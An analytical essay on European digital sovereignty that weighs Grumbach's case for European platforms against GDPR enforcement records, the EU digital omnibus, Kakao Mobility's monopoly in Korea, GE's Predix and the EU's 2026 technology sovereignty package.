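Three of the four fines concern data leaving Europe, so regulators do use GDPR on matters of sovereignty. *Digitaler Omnibus*, running coverage by the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that a Microsoft subsidiary more recently received a record fine over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr.

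The size of the fines is a poor guide to what companies have paid. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's fine, though it agreed that Amazon had broken the law, and the regulator must now reconsider the penalty. Schrems cited an Irish public broadcaster's estimate that companies had paid only 0.3% of what they owed in Ireland. Denis said that the French state recovers about 98% of CNIL's fines. The gap exists mainly because an appeal suspends payment in Ireland, where cases take years. The 0.3% therefore reflects delay as much as failure to collect, but a company that can postpone a fine for years has less reason to change.

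Ireland matters so much because GDPR gives the leading role to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office, and most of the big platforms chose Dublin. Other regulators can overrule the lead authority, and Denis knew of nine cases in which they had. Schrems would move oversight of the largest platforms to a European regulator. He also pointed out that fewer than 1.3% of complaints in Europe end in a fine, though regulators can settle complaints in other ways.

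Enforcement also supports Grumbach's claim that the rules fall mostly on foreign companies, at least when measured by the value of fines. Since 2019 CNIL has imposed €953 million in fines over cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, under an EU directive separate from the GDPR. Large foreign platforms account for €903 million of that, or 95%. Denis said she targets them for their effect on people's rights, not their nationality. Small European firms have to follow the same rules, and the fines don't measure what compliance costs them.

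Privacy campaigners draw a different conclusion from the weak enforcement. Bastien Le Querrec of the French group La Quadrature du Net told the Assemblée nationale that GDPR could challenge the dominance of the big technology companies if regulators applied it. According to Schrems, American companies say separate European services would cost too much, yet they provide at least partly separate ones in China, where the state enforces its laws. Grumbach could answer that China can threaten to do without American companies because it has its own. Better enforcement would probably change what platforms do in Europe, but it would not by itself give European customers another supplier.

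### Nocetti's two readings of Europe's position

Nocetti compares the "digital colony" view with a more hopeful one. He finds some truth in the first, since European countries helped the American companies expand and moved their own production abroad. But he thinks it puts too much weight on states and too little on individuals' control over their own data, and obscures how much countries depend on each other. The more hopeful view is based on Europe's strengths. The value of its technology companies had quadrupled in five years, and it had more software developers than the United States and the largest number of leading AI scientists. Those figures come from a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who had good reason to choose encouraging ones, and Europe still lags in AI models despite its scientists.

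Nocetti thinks the realistic aim is for Europe to choose whom it depends on and for what. This is more useful than Grumbach and Zanin's label because it allows for degrees: a hospital might accept American word-processing software but refuse an American host for its patients' records. The two sides are closer on GDPR than they seem. Nocetti says that the law made Europeans a force in the politics of data, but also that the focus on rights let the EU avoid the question of how to build an industry. *European Digital Sovereignty*, written by legal scholars, goes further in Grumbach's direction. It calls the EU's faith in common rules naive and argues that this faith has not enabled Brussels to govern digital matters effectively.

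### The digital omnibus

The European Commission now says something similar. When it presented its "digital omnibus", Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that "regulation alone is not enough", as IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* reported. She wanted Europe to move from making rules to innovating, and the omnibus tries to help by loosening and simplifying the EU's digital laws.

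The Commission proposed the part on data on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It presented the changes as technical, but Schrems considers some of them far-reaching. One would narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same data might fall under GDPR at one company and not at another. Another would let developers cite their "legitimate interests" to use personal data for AI without asking for consent. A third could restrict people's right to see the data a company holds on them. *Digitaler Omnibus* notes that Uber drivers have used that right to defend themselves as workers.

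In 2026, EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI part of the package that postpones many of the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The changes to GDPR are not yet law, but the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the present definition of personal data and make AI training easier. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises the position for weakening privacy.

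The European Parliament has to settle its own position before the final negotiations. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that divisions within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, paused Parliament's talks.

Grumbach wrote his main texts on Europe before this proposal, but his argument suggests a problem with it. Easier AI training would help Mistral, but it would also help Meta, which already holds what millions of Europeans have posted on its networks. If the feedback loop works as he describes, the companies with the most data would gain the most.

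## What Grumbach proposes: European platforms and the example of Seoul

Grumbach most wants Europe to have its own platforms, which easier rules for AI would not provide. In his 2017 article, he wanted European platforms that could compete with the American ones, and he rejected the idea of building "dikes" against foreign platforms. People had adopted the foreign platforms because they offered a better service, potentially at a lower price, and he thought the change was largely irreversible.

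Grumbach proposed European platforms so that more of the money and jobs that platforms create would stay in Europe, and so that Europe would be regulating its own companies. He considered the second reason essential because the rules for platforms affect much besides the economy.

### Which platforms Europe should build

Grumbach accepted that Google and others already dominated some sectors, but he pointed to health, education and energy, where the market was still open. Electricity is his clearest example. A grid with many solar roofs and wind turbines has thousands of small producers, and somebody has to match their output, which changes with the weather, to demand at every moment. He thought a platform was the best way to do this. Whoever ran it would also help set the sector's norms, such as whose car charges first when power is short.

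Doctolib, a large European health platform founded in Paris in 2013, lets patients in France, Germany and Italy book medical appointments. It stands between patients and doctors just as Grumbach describes. But a European company can control this intermediation and still rent its infrastructure from an American one. In 2021, when people in France were using Doctolib to book Covid vaccinations, it kept its data on Amazon's servers.

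Grumbach also worried that large foreign platforms would profit most from open public data. He cited China, where public authorities hold competitions for access to data and so keep some control over who makes money from it. But a city then has to choose which companies get access, and residents may lose a useful feature, such as live bus times, in an app they already have. The Commission's digital omnibus would take a milder approach by letting public bodies charge very large companies more for reusing public data.

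He advised established firms to keep the data about their own markets and use it to improve what they sell before a platform does. He thought very few firms understood the problem.

### Why Europe has so few platforms

One of the obstacles Grumbach names is that European start-ups cannot find enough venture capital to grow fast, so they either fail or sell to an American company that wants their technology or users. Booking.com, for example, began in the Netherlands, and the American company Priceline bought it in 2005 for about $133 million. Under American ownership, it became one of the largest travel platforms in the world.

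Complicated European rules are another obstacle for companies that want to serve the whole continent. Grumbach also blames political and business elites who never learned how the digital economy works and spend their effort protecting firms that will have to adapt or disappear. Local administrations have shrinking budgets, ageing staff and little knowledge of digital markets. He says cities that want local platforms should provide the staff and money for them, but he does not say how much this would cost or where the money would come from.

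### What happened after Seoul blocked Uber

Grumbach's model for a city is Seoul, which "blocked the arrival of Uber thus allowing a local competitor to emerge". This fits awkwardly with his warning against dikes. In the next sentence he adds that there is probably little benefit in keeping a particular platform out. He wants a reasonable balance of power between a territory and the platforms that operate there.

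Uber had in fact arrived in Seoul in 2013. The city objected to UberX, in which people carried passengers in their own cars, because Korean law did not allow it. Prosecutors charged Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, in December 2014, and Uber withdrew UberX in March 2015. That same month Kakao, the company behind Korea's most popular messaging app, launched an app for calling licensed taxis.

The timing supports Grumbach's argument, but Kakao had other advantages. Most Koreans with a smartphone already used its messaging app, and taxi drivers had no reason to fight a service that brought them passengers. Uber could still offer licensed taxis in Seoul after 2015, but attracted far fewer customers. Korean policy protected taxis rather than local platforms as such, and Kakao benefited because it worked with taxis. In 2020 parliament changed the law in a way that ended the main service of Tada,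 a Korean company that carried passengers in rented vans with drivers.

Kakao's taxi business, Kakao Mobility, then became about as dominant as Grumbach's feedback loop would predict. By 2022 it had 96% of ordinary taxi calls made through apps, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Call Blocking' Abuse*. It had also started a franchise, in which taxis carry its brand and pay it fees. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, found that from May 2021 Kakao asked four rival franchises to pay commission or hand over real-time information on their drivers and trips. Two gave Kakao the data. The other two, Tada and Wooty, refused, so Kakao stopped sending ordinary calls to their drivers, many of whom left. Kakao's share of the franchise market rose from 51% in 2020 to 79% in 2022.

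The only real competitor left in that market was Wooty, which had less than a tenth of Kakao's share. Wooty was a joint venture between the Korean company Tmap Mobility and Uber, whose UberX service Seoul had driven out seven years earlier.

Korea is therefore a test of Grumbach's belief that regulation is different when the platform is domestic. The authorities have certainly been active, but with mixed results:

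| Date | Action against Kakao Mobility | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Fine of 27.1 billion won (about $20 million) for a dispatch algorithm that favoured its own franchise | The Seoul High Court cancelled it in May 2025, and the authority appealed to the Supreme Court |
| October 2024 | Provisional fine of 72.4 billion won for blocking rivals' calls | The authority cut it to 15.1 billion won in December 2024, and Kakao sued |
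| January 2026 | Criminal charges against the company, its chief executive and two other executives over the blocked calls | The trial was under way in June 2026 |

The algorithm case concerned the power of the company that matches drivers with passengers. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility's 'Secret Preferential Treatment'* reported the authority's finding that drivers in Kakao's franchise earned between 1.04 and 2.21 times as much in fares per month as other drivers. But the court annulled every measure the authority had taken, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. The second fine was reduced because financial regulators had decided that Kakao was overstating its sales, and the authority had to recalculate the fine from the lower figure, as Asia Business Daily's *'Call Blocking' Abuse Kakao Mobility Fine Reduced* explains.

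At the trial, Kakao's lawyers argued that even a monopolist cannot be forced to share the source of its competitive strength, according to Edaily's *'콜 차단 의혹' 카카오모빌리티 "거래상 지위 남용 조건 충족 안 해* (2026). Prosecutors accuse the company of demanding that kind of information from its smaller rivals, including where their taxis set off and which routes they took, according to MLex's *Kakao Mobility indicted in South Korea over alleged taxi call-blocking scheme* (2026).

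Korean prosecutors could charge the people who run the company, which is much harder when they live in California. To that extent Grumbach is right about domestic platforms. But local ownership did not prevent a monopoly, and it made little difference to drivers who depended on Kakao's calls. If the feedback loop is as strong as Grumbach thinks, a European champion would behave in much the same way, and Europe would need a plan, which he does not offer, to keep the champion's rivals in business.

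His other reason, that the money stays at home, is also only partly true. The American investment fund TPG is Kakao Mobility's second-largest shareholder. 류 (2026), in *카카오모빌리티 美 상장 갈등 결국 국제중재로*, reports that TPG wanted to sell its stake through a US listing, which Kakao's board voted against in September 2026. TPG has since started international arbitration, claiming more than $1.1 billion. The company's jobs and head office are in Korea, but part of its value belongs to Americans. A European platform that grew on American venture capital would be in the same position.

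### General Electric's industrial operating system

Grumbach gave General Electric (GE), the American maker of jet engines and turbines, as an example of an established firm that understood the danger. GE was building Predix, which it described as an operating system for industry. Sensors on a machine sent data to Predix, and software looked for signs that a part was about to fail. GE wanted other manufacturers to use Predix too, and outside developers to write programs for it, as they do for phones. In 2015 GE set a goal of becoming one of the world's ten largest software companies by 2020.

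GE had hoped for $15 billion in software revenue by 2020 but fell far short. In 2017, the year of Grumbach's article, it gave up building its own data centres for Predix and turned to Amazon and Microsoft. A new chief executive cut spending on software, and in December 2018 GE announced that it would move the business into a separate company with about $1.2 billion in annual revenue. The planned company never became independent. When GE split up, the software business went to its energy company, GE Vernova, which became independent in 2024.

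GE had done what Grumbach recommended, and had more data about its own machines than anyone else. The feedback loop was probably too weak. Data from a gas turbine do little to help predict when a bottling machine will break, so each new kind of customer needed separate work and did not make the service much better for the others. Many manufacturers were also reluctant to let another industrial company see their production. Software for GE's own turbines and for power grids survived. A European firm such as Siemens or Airbus may be wiser to use data to improve its own products than to try to become the platform for a whole industry.

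### The EU's 2026 package and EuroStack

Since 2026 the EU has been trying to build technology as well as regulate it. On 3 June the Commission presented a technology sovereignty package with two proposed laws (the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act), a strategy for open-source software, and a plan for AI in energy. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not depend on others for technologies "that keep our hospitals running".

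EuroStack, an association of European technology companies, has its own answer. The economist Cristina Caffarra and Yann Lechelle, who runs a software company that grew out of Inria, explained it to French members of parliament in March, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2026) records. The three programmes differ as follows:

| | Grumbach (2017) | EU package (2026) | EuroStack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
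| Funding | More venture capital and better-equipped administrations, with no sums | Targets of €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud and AI, and €2 billion for open source | No extra funding for suppliers |
| Public purchasing | No specific proposal | Cloud services that meet a sovereignty level suited to the task | A share of public spending for European suppliers |
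| New requirements | None, though he suggests linking public data to support for local platforms | Risk assessments by governments, and extra marks for bidders who contribute to Europe's technology industry | Possibly open-source software in public tenders |
| Legal status | An academic's suggestions | Proposals for the two laws, which Parliament and the member states can still change | A campaign with no legal force |

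The EU's large sums are mostly targets for total public and private investment, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). The Commission wants to use a smaller amount of public money to attract private investors, who will invest only if they expect a profit. Much of the public money depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

The cloud act deals with a decline that the Commission's own figures show clearly. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three foreign companies hold more than 70%. The proposal aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. It would also sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, which Großwald's *European Commission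 Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can show that it is independent of countries outside the EU.
3. The service also meets tests of European ownership, control and staffing.
4. The whole supply chain is transparent and under control, and no outside country can interfere.

An American company's data centre near Paris could meet level 1, although the CLOUD Act would still apply to it. Most public services would need nothing stricter: Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, puts about 70% of public-sector activities at that level. Irion and Warso expect the European act to preserve the status quo. They think even level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the big American providers, and they criticise the Commission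 for leaving hardware out of the assessment.

Other parts of the act would do more for European suppliers. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to score bids partly on the bidder's contribution to a European industry, whatever the value of the contract, as Eubelius explains in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The Commission could also buy such services on behalf of member states, according to the Malta Business Bureau's *CADA Brief* (2026). This would help with one of the obstacles Grumbach identifies, since a small town could use a contract negotiated by people who know the market.

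None of this is law yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, reports that several European organizations support the proposal, while others, mostly non-European, call it discriminatory.

Another difference is that the package is mainly about chips, data centres and cloud services, while Grumbach wanted companies that connect people. A hospital could move its records to a French cloud and still let an American platform manage its appointments and learn which patients need which doctors. In 2021 the reverse was true of Doctolib, a French booking platform that used an American cloud. Europe would need both kinds of company to be independent, but the 2026 package does much less for platforms, the kind Grumbach cared about most.

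EuroStack is closer to Grumbach on regulation. Caffarra said that Europe had regulated a great deal but had not built on the scale it needed. She and Lechelle disagree with him about funding. Grumbach thought start-ups lacked capital, while Lechelle told the members of parliament that capital arrives once a company has orders. Lechelle thinks that Europe already has suppliers for most services, but that they are small and sell separate products, while American companies sell everything in one package.

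Lechelle cited an estimate that €260 billion a year leaves Europe for foreign technology suppliers. Redirecting 1% of that would bring European firms €2.6 billion, more than twice the annual revenue of OVH, one of Europe's largest cloud companies. EuroStack's members would receive much of this money, so they have an interest in the argument. Caffarra estimates that governments control only a minority of the spending, with private buyers accounting for 80% of demand. She hopes these buyers will follow the public sector, perhaps through alliances, since few firms want to switch alone.

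Grumbach's own theory supports EuroStack on this point. If a service improves through its users and their data, money without users will not be enough, and a guaranteed first customer may be worth more than another investor. The effect should be stronger for a booking platform than for cloud storage, where the provider normally learns little from its customers' files.

### Can Europe still catch up?

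In *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance*, the former diplomat Buhler (2026) welcomes the package as protection for critical technology but thinks the goal of making Europe an "AI continent" may be out of reach. By his count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will spend roughly $720 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The EU's target for data centres is €200 billion by 2036, or about €20 billion a year, an amount the four companies spend in less than two weeks.

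This is a strong reason to choose a few areas where Europe has an advantage, such as ASML's chip-printing machines. But Buhler also describes a "middle technology trap" that makes the choice harder. European companies have 11 of the world's 50 largest research budgets, and 58% of that money goes into cars. Volkswagen spent about €20 billion on research in 2024, while SAP, Europe's largest software company, spent about €5 billion. If Europe invests only where it is already strong, it will mostly improve mature products and fall further behind in newer ones.

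Grumbach's 2017 proposal avoids part of this problem because he chose sectors for their openness rather than for Europe's existing strength. It was also far cheaper than a race to build the best AI models, since an appointment service does not need a giant data centre. But Europe had limited time to act on the advice. American companies have had nine more years to enter these markets, and many European schools now run on Google's or Microsoft's software.

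Giving up has become riskier too. Buhler reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, on grounds of national security, to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic has since made a later version, Fable 5.2, generally available. The order still shows that Washington can do directly what Grumbach feared. A European company that had built its product on one of those models would have needed a replacement at once, though not necessarily the best in the world. Being able to keep essential services running is a more realistic aim for Europe than overtaking the United States, and much of the package could help achieve it.

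### Platforms and the limits of the planet

Grumbach also wanted platforms for environmental reasons, which have little to do with the United States. He thinks societies will have to adapt to a deteriorating environment and will do so "with and through digital platforms". Governments have been poor at agreeing on common environmental goals and worse at acting on them. They also divide their work by territory and ministry, while farming, energy, transport and wildlife all affect each other. A platform can collect data across those divisions and match what people consume with what is available.

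The publisher's summary of Grumbach's *L'empire des algorithmes* (2022) describes digital technology as a means of controlling a growing share of "actors" in real time, including people, machines and parts of the natural environment. It presents the digital revolution and the environmental crisis as parts of the same acceleration since the 1950s, and describes thinking about one without the other as an illusion.

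In the electricity example, a platform could set thousands of parked cars to charge on a windy night and delay charging on a still evening. The grid would then need fewer gas power stations in reserve. The case for platforms is strong here because the goal is clear and nobody could coordinate so many cars by hand.

It is weaker for consumption as a whole. A shopping platform earns more when people buy more, so its owner has little reason to use its data to make them buy less. Grumbach was unsure whether platforms had so far led to a better distribution of resources. Platforms also use resources, and tripling Europe's data-centre capacity will require a great deal of electricity, even if the new buildings are efficient.

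Privacy is a harder problem, because detailed electricity readings can show when a family gets up, goes to work and takes a holiday. Grumbach noted in 2017 that most writing on data ethics was about protecting individuals, and he thought platforms' role in making society sustainable was among the most serious questions. He did not say how much privacy people should give up for sustainability.

Managing electricity use may not require people to give up much privacy. The grid could send out a price every few minutes, and a device in each home could decide when to charge the car without reporting what the family was doing. This resembles the contact-tracing system in which each phone did its own comparison. But a platform needs to know more about individuals the more it is meant to steer their behaviour. A government that wanted to limit each person's flights or fuel would need to know who had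 used what, however the system was designed.

The environmental argument is also in tension with national sovereignty. If the United States, China and Europe each build their own platforms and guard their data, nobody will have the view of the whole planet that Grumbach thinks adaptation requires. He presents both ideas in the 2017 article without resolving the tension. Separate platforms could still share some information, as weather services on both sides did throughout the Cold War. But weather data gave neither side much commercial advantage, and rivals would find it much harder to share data on energy use, harvests and transport.
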